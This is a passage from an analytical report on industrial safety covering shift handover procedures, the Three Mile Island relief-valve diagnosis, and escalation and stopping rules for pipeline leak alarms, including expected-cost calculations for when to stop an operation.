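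The supervisors followed the site's normal practice. They met face to face, kept written logs and had displays available, all of which appear in guidance on good handovers. But the company had never decided which information was essential, and nobody checked whether that information had passed from one supervisor to the next.

### A good handover, step by step

The following procedure combines the guidance that Wilkinson and Lardner collected with the lessons of these accidents.

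1. The outgoing operator prepares throughout the shift and writes log entries as things happen. Yokogawa's *Shift-Handover*, a guide from a control-system supplier, points out that the most important events often come in the busiest periods, when operators take the shortest notes. By the end of a 12-hour shift they may have forgotten the details.
2. The outgoing operator completes a log with fixed headings, such as the state of the plant, changes since the last handover, equipment out of service, open permits, active alarms and expected events. If there is nothing to report under a heading, the operator writes that, because a blank could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody thought about it.
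3. The two operators meet face to face at the displays, with the log in front of them. On a 12-hour shift this may take up to 30 minutes, though a simple operation needs less. The company pays for the overlap, keeps telephone calls short and avoids scheduling critical tasks at that time.
4. For each important entry, the outgoing operator explains the situation and the incoming operator asks questions. The incoming operator then describes what should happen next, and the outgoing operator confirms or corrects the description. Repeating a message shows only that the person heard it, whereas a prediction shows whether they understood it.
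5. They go through the open alarms together, including alarms that are shelved, suppressed or out of service, and compare the log with the displays. They also review overridden safety systems and unfinished maintenance, looking up each piece of equipment and not just each job.
6. The incoming operator accepts responsibility aloud, for example by saying "I have the unit", and both record the time. Until then, the outgoing operator answers every alarm. If the plant is unstable, they postpone the transfer or both stay at the desk.
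7. The incoming operator independently checks the main readings soon after taking over, and knows how to reach the outgoing operator with questions.

Handover headings should come from an analysis of what the incoming person needs. British air traffic controllers, who hand over about every ninety minutes, use the mnemonic PRAWNS: pressure, runway, area sectors, weather, non-standard information and flight data strips. A refinery needs a different list, but it can use the same method of deciding in advance what every handover must include.

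Some handovers need more time. HSE's guidance, as Wilkinson and Lardner summarise it, treats a handover as high-risk if someone is returning from a long absence, an experienced person is handing over to an inexperienced one, the plant is in an upset, maintenance will continue into the next shift, or a safety system is overridden. At Piper Alpha, maintenance on pump A was continuing, and at Texas City, the unit was in the middle of a start-up. Offshore workers commonly return after two or three weeks away, so they need a reading file covering the whole absence as well as the previous shift's log. Wilkinson and Lardner have heard of crews relying too much on quick conversations in the heliport lounge.

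Longer shifts reduce the number of handovers but don't remove the problem. Two 12-hour shifts a day require 14 handovers a week, while three 8-hour shifts require 21. Longer shifts also allow more maintenance jobs to finish within one shift. But the same two people often hand the operation back and forth, as at Buncefield, and may never meet the day staff who arrange repairs. At one British nuclear site, the incoming shift manager led a 15-minute standing meeting of both shifts after the individual handovers. Such a meeting gives others a chance to correct a mistake that the two operators share.

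### What US pipeline law requires

The US control-room rule appears in two sections of the federal regulations, 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for hazardous liquids such as crude oil. Both require companies to record every handover and to have procedures for when a different controller takes over, including what information the controllers exchange. The liquids rule also requires these procedures to follow section 5 of the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 1168.

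Recording a shift change and recording what people said during it are separate requirements. A list of names and times shows who was responsible for the pipeline at 4 a.m., but not whether that person knew about an earlier leak alarm. The gas rule lets each company decide what information its controllers must exchange and sets no minimum length for the handover.

The rule also requires companies to identify, at least once a calendar month, inhibited safety-related alarms and manually entered readings left in place for longer than the work required. With two shifts a day, about 60 handovers take place between monthly checks. A company that wants each incoming controller to know about inhibited alarms therefore has to include them in its own handover procedure.

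Regulators issued the rule in December 2009, but companies did not have to implement the handover procedures until October 2011, more than a year after Enbridge's unwritten handovers on Line 6B.

### The evidence for structured handovers

Investigators find bad handovers after accidents, but that does not show how much a better procedure would help. Plocher and colleagues tested a procedure meant to improve handovers at a refinery in Durban, South Africa. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a research group led by the control-system manufacturer Honeywell, paid for the study.

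Ten pairs of experienced operators used a simulator of a distillation unit. In each pair, one operator dealt with a power failure or a burst steam line, shut the unit down and handed over to the second operator, who restarted it. They then swapped roles and handled the other fault. For one handover they used the refinery's ordinary log, which had general headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". For the other they used a log with a built-in checklist of more specific items.

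| Measure | Ordinary log | Checklist log |
|---|---|---|
| Expected items that the first operator wrote down | 57% | 76% |
| Items that the second operator recalled after the handover | 42% | 51% |
| Questions that the second operator answered correctly while working | 49% | 56% |
| Average length of the handover | 280 seconds | 324 seconds |

Only the improvement in the written log was statistically significant. Recall and correct answers also improved, but with ten pairs those gains could be due to chance. Every pair used the checklist log second, because practice with the checklist might have improved later entries in the ordinary log. The checklist may therefore have benefited from the operators' growing familiarity with the simulator. The researchers also designed the faults to include every category on the checklist, whereas a real fault may produce something that no heading covers.

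Even with the better log, the incoming operators remembered only about half of the important items immediately after the handover. This is a good reason to keep the log open at the desk during the shift. It also suggests that companies should not judge handovers by the quality of the written entries alone.

The consortium also analysed reports of 32 incidents, mostly at refineries and chemical plants. JPT's *Abnormal-Situation Management in Offshore Operations* (2013) summarises the work, which had not been peer reviewed. The analysts counted an operational failure wherever better practice could have prevented the incident or reduced its effects. The three most common types made up 38% of the failures and concerned hazard analysis and communication, first-line leadership, and continuous improvement systems. Handover was not one of the three. The analysis does not include comparable plants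 without incidents, so it can't show how often equally poor handovers did no harm.

*Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Emily Patterson and colleagues, 2004) draws on observations and interviews from NASA's Johnson Space Center, Canadian nuclear power plants, a US railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. It reports evidence that 19 of 21 handover strategies were used in at least one setting. For example, incoming staff raised topics of their own and looked at historical data before the briefing. Outgoing staff explained their attitude to possible changes of plan, and might delay the transfer when they were worried about the stability of the process. The study is good evidence that such practices are feasible in demanding work, but it did not measure whether they prevented errors.

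The consultants Wilkinson and Lardner trace many of the handover recommendations in medicine, aviation and spaceflight to Lardner's own 1992 master's thesis and the reviews that followed it, so agreement among these recommendations is weaker evidence than it looks. Wilkinson and Lardner conclude that industry needs to apply existing guidance more than it needs new research. That is reasonable for basic measures such as overlapping shifts, but the Durban experiment leaves it uncertain how much a checklist helps.

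The largest study of how handover methods affect harm comes from hospitals. I-PASS is a handover method for doctors whose name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the information and asks questions. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS for trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals and compared 10,740 admissions before and after.

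Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no concurrent control group, so other improvements in care could account for part of the change. Harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed roughly constant, which makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier or that the researchers missed more problems. But a general improvement in safety could also have reduced only preventable harm. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme combined the mnemonic with training, written templates, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the results can't show whether the mnemonic alone would have helped.

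Hospitals are useful to study because medical errors are common enough to count. A refinery might operate for decades without a major explosion, so no practical trial could show that a new log had prevented one. The I-PASS results make it more plausible that better handovers reduce harm, but the 30% figure should not be applied to industrial accidents.

### The claim that 5% of the time holds 40% of the incidents

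Articles about handover often repeat a much more dramatic figure. In *How Digital Shift Logbooks Reduce Downtime & Miscommunication*, Walker (2026) claims that 40% of all plant incidents occur during shift handover and that handover takes less than 5% of operating time. Wolters Kluwer (2020) also applies the 5% to the handover itself.

Yokogawa's guide has a similar headline, but its text reports that an unnamed oil company found that 40% of its incidents occurred during start-up, shutdown and changeover, which took less than 5% of operations staff time. "Changeover" here probably means switching the plant between operating modes, but a reader could easily take it to mean a change of crew. Two half-hour handovers a day take up 4.2% of the time, which also fits the "less than 5%" figure and may have helped the mistake spread.

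Yokogawa cites the 2009 National Safety Conference of the US refiners' association as the source, but no session title in the conference programme (NPRA, 2009) mentions handover or start-up. EHS Today and JPT's *Process Safety and Operational Integrity Rely on Effective Shift Handovers* repeat the start-up wording without a reference. The original data therefore remain unknown, including the number of incidents and how an incident was defined.

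Two ExxonMobil engineers give a related figure with a clearer origin in Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*. They write that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations, such as start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies, but has more than half of its process safety incidents then. They cite 1998 articles by the consultant Ian Duguid. Duguid's *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (2008) describes a database that had grown to 1,000 incidents.

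If half of the incidents occur in 10% of the time, they are nine times as frequent per hour as in the remaining 90%. The 40% and 5% figures would give a ratio of about 13. Either ratio is plausible for start-ups, when operators do unfamiliar work by hand. The claim about handover is much less plausible, because if two ten-minute handovers a day contained 40% of all incidents, incidents would be about 47 times as frequent during handovers as at other times.

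Counting incidents during the handover would also miss most of the damage a bad handover causes. Piper Alpha exploded about four hours after the night crew took over, and the explosion at Texas City came more than seven hours after the morning shift change. Parke, Hobbs and Kanki claim in *Passing the Baton* that errors and accidents in dynamic industries are disproportionately common *after* a handover. To measure this, a company would have to compare incident rates in each hour of the shift while allowing for the type of work, because a start-up soon after a shift change could raise the rate even if the handover was perfect.

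### When the checklist becomes a ritual

Critics of checklists object that people soon complete them without thinking. A log full of ticks may then be worse than an empty one, because it reassures managers and the next shift. Some evidence comes from surgery. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had encouraged checklists by requiring hospitals to report their use. Deaths there fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

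Thoughtless use of the checklist may explain the weaker result in Ontario. The first study may also have overestimated the benefit, since it too compared patients before and after the change. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent. Neither study concerned shift handovers, but together they show that adopting a checklist does not guarantee the improvement found in an early trial.

A company can test whether its operators complete a handover checklist carefully by comparing the entries with the control system's records. Suppose the log has a box for "no suppressed alarms", and the records show suppressed alarms at 10 of the last 30 handovers. If operators ticked the box at 9 of those 10 handovers and at all of the other 20, a tick lowers the probability of a suppressed alarm only from 33% to 31%. The tick then gives the next operator almost no information, although the log looks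 complete.

The remedy is to ask for information that an operator can't give without checking. An entry that requires the current tank level, the rate of rise and the time at which the level will reach the limit is harder to complete from habit than a box marked "levels checked". The incoming operator can write down the next event they expect, so the record shows what they understood. Companies should also remove headings that never affect a decision. Wilkinson and Lardner warn that unnecessary information devalues the whole system. Answering detailed questions takes more effort than ticking boxes, so it makes sense to reserve the most demanding ones for open alarms, overridden safety systems and high-risk handovers.

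## When a new shift catches what the old one missed

An incoming operator sometimes sees at once that the outgoing crew has misunderstood a problem. Safety researchers often call this "fresh eyes", and some treat it as a benefit of changing shifts. The argument assumes that the newcomer is not committed to the old explanation, examines the raw evidence and not just a summary, and is heard by people who can act. The shift C operator on Line 6B met the first two conditions, but his doubts did not lead to a field check. The usual example of success is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a supervisor who arrived almost two hours after it began is often credited with finding the leak.

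### The valve and the light

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 began to stop. Without that water, the steam generators carried less heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump stopped. So far, everything had worked as designed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

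A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve was off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, although the light did not show the valve's position. Over the next 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, more than a third of the total.

The relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure and normally holds both water and steam. Operators used its water level to judge how much water the whole system held. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere boiled, and the steam pushed liquid into the pressurizer. The level therefore rose while the system was emptying. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control. Emergency pumps started adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, but after two and a half minutes operator Edward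 Frederick shut one down and cut the other's flow to less than 100.

The pipe below the relief valve was hot, which was good evidence of a leak. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close the block valve, a backup in the same line, at 130°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because one of the valves leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the high reading to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. He remembered a reading of about 230°F, but plant records show the temperature reached 285°F.

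### Who had the block valve closed

An engineer telephoned Brian Mehler, another shift supervisor, at about 5:00 a.m. He was called because the plant normally brought in a second supervisor after a reactor shutdown, not because a shift change was scheduled. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler* (1979), recorded seven weeks later, he described what he did after arriving at about 5:45.

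Mehler saw a pressure of roughly 900 psi, less than half the normal value, and a pressurizer level at the top of its scale. He thought either the pressurizer's heaters were off or the system was leaking, and he checked both. A colleague, Carl Guthrie, found that the heater breakers were closed, so the heaters had power. Mehler called up the temperatures below the relief valve and the two safety valves. The safety valves were within a couple of degrees of each other, and the relief valve was about 26 degrees hotter. He told the shift foreman, Fred Scheimann, to close the block valve, and the pressure began to recover.

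The President's Commission puts the closure at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. Mehler's own times do not match that time well. He thought he had called up the temperatures at about 5:55, but his interviewer remembered a computer printout from around 6:18, a time that agrees better with the pressure record. Mehler also said he had arrived only about fifteen minutes before the pressure rose, but 5:45 is 37 minutes before 6:22.

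It is also uncertain whether he deserves the credit. Leland Rogers, the site representative of the reactor's manufacturer, joined a conference call shortly after 6:00 and asked whether the block valve was shut. Someone checked and reported that it was. Frederick testified both that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it and that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. The President's Commission did not settle the question.

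### How far the three premises hold

Mehler had not heard Zewe's explanation, so he was not committed to it. He learned only after giving the order that the crew had already looked at the same temperatures and dismissed them. If they had told him this first, he might not have looked at the temperatures himself.

But he may also have had better evidence. The crew told him that they had seen no difference between the three temperatures. Mehler later suggested, as a guess, that hot fluid from the relief valve had spread through a shared pipe and warmed all the sensors. If the difference appeared only later, an equally alert member of the original crew could have found it at 6:18 too.

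Several other newcomers had failed to find the leak. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and recognised that something was very odd, since he had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure, but he did not trace the cause to the valve. Mehler said that Michael Ross and Ken Bryan, who were not in the original four-man crew, were also in the room when he arrived. Mentioning only Mehler makes a fresh look seem more reliable than it was.

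Mehler had heard that on another shift, steam bubbles had formed in the hot legs, the pipes that carry hot water from the reactor to the steam generators, so he understood that steam could be pushing up the pressurizer level. A newcomer with the same training and experience as the old crew would be more likely to repeat its mistake.

He also had no trouble getting people to listen. He held a senior operator's licence for both units and had the same rank as Zewe, and closing a backup valve was quick and inexpensive. A junior newcomer has a harder time persuading others to stop a pipeline.

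### Why the accident continued

Closing the valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water. By 6:15, seven minutes before the operators closed the valve, the water had fallen below the top of the reactor core. At 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been uncovered. The operators did not restore high-pressure injection until about 7:20, nearly an hour after they closed the valve, and then kept it on for only 18 minutes. Parts of the core probably reached 3,500 to 4,000°F.

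Mehler had taken the right step without full information. He thought the relief valve was "weeping", or leaking slightly, and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that he had not realised how much water was gone. He had not checked the injection flow, and the panel for the water collecting in the reactor building was behind the main console. He expected no further trouble once the pressure recovered. He planned to enter the building and vent the steam from the hot legs by hand, but radiation alarms at about 6:45 made that impossible.

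Eight hours after he arrived, Mehler himself explained away a real warning. At about 1:50 p.m., hydrogen from the damaged core exploded and the building's spray pumps started, which they should do only at 30 psi. The gauge was back at one or two psi by the time he looked, so the operators switched the pumps off. He then found a spike of 32 or 33 psi on the recorder, and his first thought was that somebody had interfered with the instrument. The spike explained why the pumps had started, but an explosion didn't fit the picture of the accident he had formed by then.

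### Woods's simulator results

The most quoted evidence comes from *Some results on operator performance in emergency events* (1984) by David Woods, who also co-wrote the paper on fixation errors with De Keyser. Woods analysed 99 simulated nuclear emergencies in which 23 experienced crews faced eight different events. As James Reason summarises in *Human Error* (1990), the crews caught about half of the errors in which they intended the right action but carried it out wrongly, but none of their misdiagnoses, which came to light only when someone from outside noticed them.

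The contrast makes sense because an operator who presses the wrong button soon sees an unexpected result, whereas an operator with the wrong diagnosis uses it to interpret the result. The finding that crews corrected none of the misdiagnoses is weaker if there were few of them. If there were 20, for example, the long-run correction rate could still be as high as about 14%. The 99 runs were also not independent, since each crew took part in about four.

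A later review by Woods and colleagues reached a milder conclusion. According to *Behind Human Error*, it combined several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies and found that corrections came "primarily from other crew members who brought a fresh point of view". A colleague on the same shift who has been busy with another part of the plant may bring such a view. Neither analysis shows how often a newcomer examined a wrong diagnosis and accepted it, as people did at Three Mile Island.

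### Shift changes in medicine

Robert Wears and colleagues observed doctors in hospital emergency departments for *Shift changes among emergency physicians* (2003). They describe a shift change as a point where information can be lost, but also as a chance to rescue a patient whose care is going wrong. This kind of observation shows that both happen, but not which is more common.

In *Critical incidents associated with intraoperative exchanges of anesthesia personnel* (1982), Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues examined 96 incidents in which one anaesthetist had relieved another during an operation. In 28 of them the relieving anaesthetist discovered an error or its cause, and in 10 the exchange itself caused a problem. Because the incidents came from interviews, they exclude errors that both anaesthetists missed, so the ratio is less encouraging than it looks.

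In *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care*, Melanie Meersch and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 1,817 patients having long operations at 12 German hospitals to either a complete change of anaesthetist or none. Of the patients with a handover, 30% died, were readmitted or had a serious complication, compared with 33% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Most patients had presumably not been misdiagnosed before the handover, so the trial does not show how well a new anaesthetist corrects a misdiagnosis.

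### When the briefing passes on the mistake

A briefing that opens with the conclusion can remove the newcomer's main advantage. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and the physician Richard Cook explain that a fixated crew's first assessment is usually reasonable given the evidence at the time. An incoming operator who first hears "the valve lifted, so the pipe is still hot" starts from the same assessment without having seen the evidence for it.

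Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested a similar effect in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had judged to match about five years earlier, and said that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Three experts said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one kept to the original judgement. Five people are too few to give a reliable rate, and comparing fingerprints is different from reading plant trends, but the story affected most of the experts even though they had the original evidence in front of them.

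Withholding the explanation can also cause errors, because a newcomer without context may overturn a correct diagnosis. Suppose that crews misdiagnose 20% of serious faults, and that an unbriefed newcomer corrects 70% of the wrong diagnoses but also rejects 5% of the right ones. The newcomer leaves 6% of faults misdiagnosed and introduces errors in another 4%, so the share of wrong diagnoses falls from 20% to 10%. If a briefing makes half of the newcomers accept whatever they hear, the share falls only to 15%. But if crews misdiagnose only 5% of faults, the unbriefed newcomer raises the share to about 6%. With these invented figures, an unbriefed newcomer reduces errors only if the crew is wrong more than about 7% of the time.

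A newcomer who disagrees should therefore ask for a check before anyone changes the plan. Mehler suspected a leak, so the valve was closed as a quick test, and the pressure recovered, which confirmed the leak. If he had been wrong, the crew could have reopened the valve.

### Three ways to use a fresh look

The simplest option is to change the order of the briefing. The outgoing operator first passes on anything that needs immediate action and says who is working on the equipment. The incoming operator then spends a few minutes reading the main trends and the alarm log, and writes down what seems to be happening before hearing the outgoing operator's explanation. The two discuss any differences between their accounts before the incoming operator takes responsibility, even if this means postponing the transfer, as it may during an upset.

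No industrial trial appears to have compared this order with the usual one. Patterson's study found the practice in use but did not measure its effect. The refinery experiment by Plocher and colleagues measured how much information reached the second operator, not whether that operator could spot a mistake in it. Going through the displays together, as Wilkinson and Lardner recommend, can catch wrong assumptions, but if the outgoing operator talks throughout, the incoming operator hears the explanation while looking at the evidence.

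The outgoing operator can also state the strongest evidence against the current diagnosis. At Three Mile Island, the operator might have said, "We think the valve is shut, but the pipe hasn't cooled." Mehler told his interviewer that such a pipe would stay hot for a while after the valve closed but would then cool. The crew's explanation therefore became less plausible with every reading that showed the pipe was still hot.

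Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a related method in *Considering the opposite* (1984). People with strong views on the death penalty judged studies that supported or contradicted them. Their bias fell when they were asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been reversed, but not when they were asked to be fair. The participants were students, not plant operators, so the result is better evidence for the wording of the question than for any particular gain in a control room. A blank headed "What does not fit?" is more likely to help than an instruction to keep an open mind, though operators could get into the habit of writing "nothing" in it.

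The third option is to bring in a reviewer after a set time rather than at the end of the shift. *Behind Human Error* calls the time in which people can correct an error before it does harm the "recovery interval". At Three Mile Island, operators had a little over two hours to protect the core, and Mehler intervened just after that. A reviewer called after 30 minutes would have had about an hour and three-quarters left. But Kunder arrived with an hour and a half left, so early arrival alone is not enough. The reviewer also needs a definite task, such as listing every path by which water could leave the system and checking each one with an instrument that does not depend on the valve's light.

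After the accident, American regulators adopted a version of this by requiring nuclear plants to have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who could reach the control room within ten minutes and advise the supervisor. They based the requirement on the accident rather than on a trial showing that it worked. In 1985 they let plants combine the post with a senior operator's job, which saves a position but makes the advisor less of an outsider.

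A control room can also accommodate one reviewer with a clear task more easily than everyone who might help. Mehler estimated that 30 to 40 people were in the control room when the plant declared a site emergency, shortly before 7:00, and perhaps 70 later in the day. He thought the noise would have made work at the panels harder.

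## Escalation: who is told, how soon, and who may stop the operation

At Three Mile Island, Mehler had the authority to order the block valve closed. Most people who suspect a problem lack that authority and have to escalate. On the telephone, escalating a problem can sound much like reporting it, asking for advice about it or handing it over. The difference is clearest when the other person doesn't respond.

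| What the operator does | What the other person owes | If there is no response |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a problem | Nothing | Nothing changes |
| Asks for advice | An opinion | The operator decides without it |
| Hands over | Acceptance of responsibility | The outgoing operator stays responsible |
| Escalates | A decision or an action by a set time | The operator calls someone else or takes a default action |

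In these terms, the Line 6B shift lead who rang the regional manager was only asking for advice.

### The parts of an escalation path

A complete escalation path has seven parts. The table shows each part for the filling tank, when the night operator understands the problem at 18:00 and the shift lead doesn't answer the page.

| Part | Rule for the tank |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The high-level alarm is active and the level is still rising |
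| Recipient | The shift lead |
| Deadline | Ten minutes to answer |
| Fallback | The on-call manager, who also has ten minutes |
| Decision right | Either of them may order the valve shut; after 20 minutes the operator may do so alone |
| Default action | The operator sends a technician to close the valve |
| Route back | If a second measurement shows that the alarm is false, the shift lead has the valve reopened, tells the unit upstream and records the cause |

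In the earlier version, the operator waited three hours for the shift lead to call back. Under these rules, the technician leaves at 18:20 and closes the valve by 18:50, with the level at 8.95 metres, even if neither manager answers.

The default action should include every step needed to make the operation safe. In July 2011 an ExxonMobil pipeline broke at the Yellowstone River in Montana. According to PHMSA (2012), controllers in Houston shut down the pumps and closed the valves at the start of the line within 10 minutes, but the remotely controlled valve just upstream of the river stayed open for another 46 minutes.

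### What the stopping rule assumes

Many escalation triggers require operators to stop if they cannot rule out the dangerous explanation within a set time, as Enbridge's 10-minute rule did. Such a rule works only if several assumptions hold.

Someone at the desk must have the authority to stop the operation, and colleagues must recognise that authority. The US control-room rule requires companies to define a controller's authority, but a controller who expects to be overruled may still ask permission before stopping.

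That person must also know what danger the signs could indicate. On 15 November 2023, a controller on an oil pipeline in the Gulf of Mexico noticed pressure changes about 45 minutes into a shift that began at 6 p.m. The company, Third Coast, did not shut the line down for nearly 13 hours, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025). NTSB reports that the company has since added a leak alarm to its control system and information on leak detection to its procedures and training.

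The company should also define "rule out" by specifying in advance what evidence is enough, such as a recovery in pressure together with a match between the volumes entering and leaving the line. Nobody can reduce the probability of a leak to zero, so a literal reading would require a stop every time, while any plausible explanation would be enough under a loose one.

T has to be long enough for someone to make the check. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) states that people can need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. It draws on a literature review, interviews and case studies, so the figure is a rough guide. If the danger develops faster than that, the stop should be automatic.

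Time limits for escalation should run from the first abnormal reading and include the time people spend consulting each other. On an ammonia pipeline operated by Magellan, pressure at a pump fell by 68 psi at 9:03:49 p.m. and the pump shut itself down. NTSB reports that the controller did not at first suspect a rupture, and at 9:11:38 asked a leak analyst whether a software fault might explain the alerts. A rupture alarm came at 9:14:40, and he immediately began shutting the line down. Counted from the pressure drop, a ten-minute limit would have started the shutdown only 51 seconds sooner, and a five-minute limit almost six minutes sooner.

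Finally, stopping must be safer than continuing. This is usually true of a pipeline, but shutting down a refinery unit requires unfamiliar manual work, during which incidents are more frequent. Some units have a safer intermediate state, such as hot circulation, in which liquid keeps moving through the unit without new feed. A rule for such a unit should require operators to put it in that state and specify when they must shut it down completely.

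### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of a real fault, D the damage per hour while the operation runs with that fault, and C the cost of a needless stop. The choice is between stopping now and running for another t hours.

If there is a fault, the operation will have to stop anyway, so stopping now adds no cost. If there is no fault, it wastes C. The expected cost of stopping is therefore (1 − p) × C. Running on costs D × t if there is a fault and nothing otherwise, for an expected cost of p × D × t. Stopping is cheaper when

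p / (1 − p) > C / (D × t)

This is the rule given earlier for checking an alarm, except that the cost of a missed fault now grows with time.

Damage per hour is hard to estimate. The National Academies note that oil escapes faster through a larger hole or at a higher pressure, and the cost of each gallon spilled depends on where it goes. NTSB's *Marathon Pipe Line LLC Pipeline Rupture and Crude Oil Release* reports that a rupture at Edwardsville, Illinois, on 11 March 2022 released about 3,500 barrels and caused $21.8 million in damage, or roughly $148 a gallon. Cleaning up the Line 6B spill cost more than $900 a gallon.

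At the Edwardsville rate, a leak of 10,000 gallons an hour causes about $1.5 million in damage an hour. Suppose a needless stop costs $75,000.

| Further running time | Stop if the probability of a leak exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 23% |
| 1 hour | 4.8% |
| 10 hours | 0.5% |

Under these thresholds, a crew can justify one short extension after another and run for hours. At a probability of 10%, running for ten more minutes has an expected cost of $25,000, compared with $67,500 for stopping, so each extension looks sensible. But if the crew extends six times without learning anything new, the expected damage is $150,000 and it still has to decide whether to stop. The time limit for that decision therefore must not restart each time someone proposes a new theory.

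To choose T, the company also needs to know how quickly staff can explain a harmless alarm. Suppose this takes ten minutes on average, with the same chance of success in each minute. The probability that a harmless alarm remains unexplained after T minutes is then e^(−T/10), or 37% after ten minutes. If the crew waits T minutes and then stops, the expected cost is

p × $25,000 × T + (1 − p) × $75,000 × e^(−T/10)

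where $25,000 is the damage per minute.

| Probability of a leak | Stop at once | T = 10 min | T = 30 min | T = 60 min | Cheapest T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $74,250 | $29,815 | $11,197 | $15,184 | 34 min |
| 10% | $67,500 | $49,832 | $78,361 | $150,167 | 10 min |
| 30% | $52,500 | $94,314 | $227,614 | $450,130 | 0 |

No single limit suits every alarm. A company could use a long limit for a weak signal and require an immediate stop when two independent instruments point to a leak. If it is unsure of the probability, a limit that is too short is safer than one that is too long. Waiting 10 minutes instead of 30 costs about $19,000 more when the probability is 1%, but waiting 30 minutes instead of stopping at once costs $175,000 more when it is 30%.

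The formula's least realistic assumption is that staff never dismiss a real leak. Suppose the probability of a leak is 10%, T is ten minutes, and staff dismiss one real leak in ten, which then runs for ten hours. This adds nearly $150,000 to the expected cost, three times the original total. The quality of the evidence staff accept for ruling out a leak can therefore matter far more than whether T is ten or fifteen minutes.

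### How false stops wear down the rule

Suppose the same pipeline has 100 unexplained leak alarms a year, of which two are real. With a ten-minute limit, staff needlessly stop the line about 36 times, which costs $2.7 million. Nearly every stop they remember was unnecessary, and the operators who ordered those stops had to explain the lost deliveries.

If the operators start ignoring the limit half the time, the company saves $1.35 million in needless stops. But about one real leak a year then continues past the limit, and a ten-hour leak costs $15 million at $1.5 million an hour. Managers see the savings every month but may go a year or more without such a leak.

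The company can reduce needless stops without abandoning the rule. If better displays let staff explain a harmless alarm in five minutes on average, needless stops fall from 36 to 13. Alternatively, managers could formally lengthen the limit to 27 minutes, which operators could keep to. That is the cheapest limit at a probability of 2%, and it would leave about seven needless stops.

False alarms can delay a required shutdown, as in the 2021 leak from the San Pedro Bay pipeline off California. Company procedures required controllers to shut down and isolate the line at the first leak alarm, but they did so only after the eighth, and the line leaked for 14 hours. The NTSB attributes their response partly to frequent earlier alarms caused by lost communications and partly to insufficient training.

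### Why concerns stop short of a decision

The person consulted about an alarm may only reassure the caller. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors in the room saw the smoke and did nothing, only 10% of the students reported it. An expert who calmly gives a harmless explanation for an alarm probably has a stronger effect than a silent stranger, because the caller has a reason to believe the expert. The caller can guard against this by asking what reading would prove the harmless explanation wrong.

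Juniors may also notice a problem and fail to press it. In a 1994 safety study, the NTSB examined 37 airline accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers commonly take turns flying. First officers may find it harder to correct a captain than the reverse, but captains may also take the controls in worse conditions, so the figure can't show how much deference contributed.

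When several people know of a problem, each may assume another has acted. Darley and Latané tested this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. By the end of the seizure, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. In *The bystander-effect* (2011), a review of later experiments, Peter Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when the emergency was clearly dangerous. An alarm may leave the danger unclear, so an escalation rule should name one person who must report it.

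Exceptions can also become normal. Diane Vaughan, whose work the Line 6B investigators drew on, introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 shuttle disaster. It describes a group gradually accepting as normal what it once treated as a sign of danger. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. When engineers found heat damage on seals from early flights, they analysed it, judged the safety margin sufficient and continued. They then used the damage they had accepted as the standard for judging the next case.

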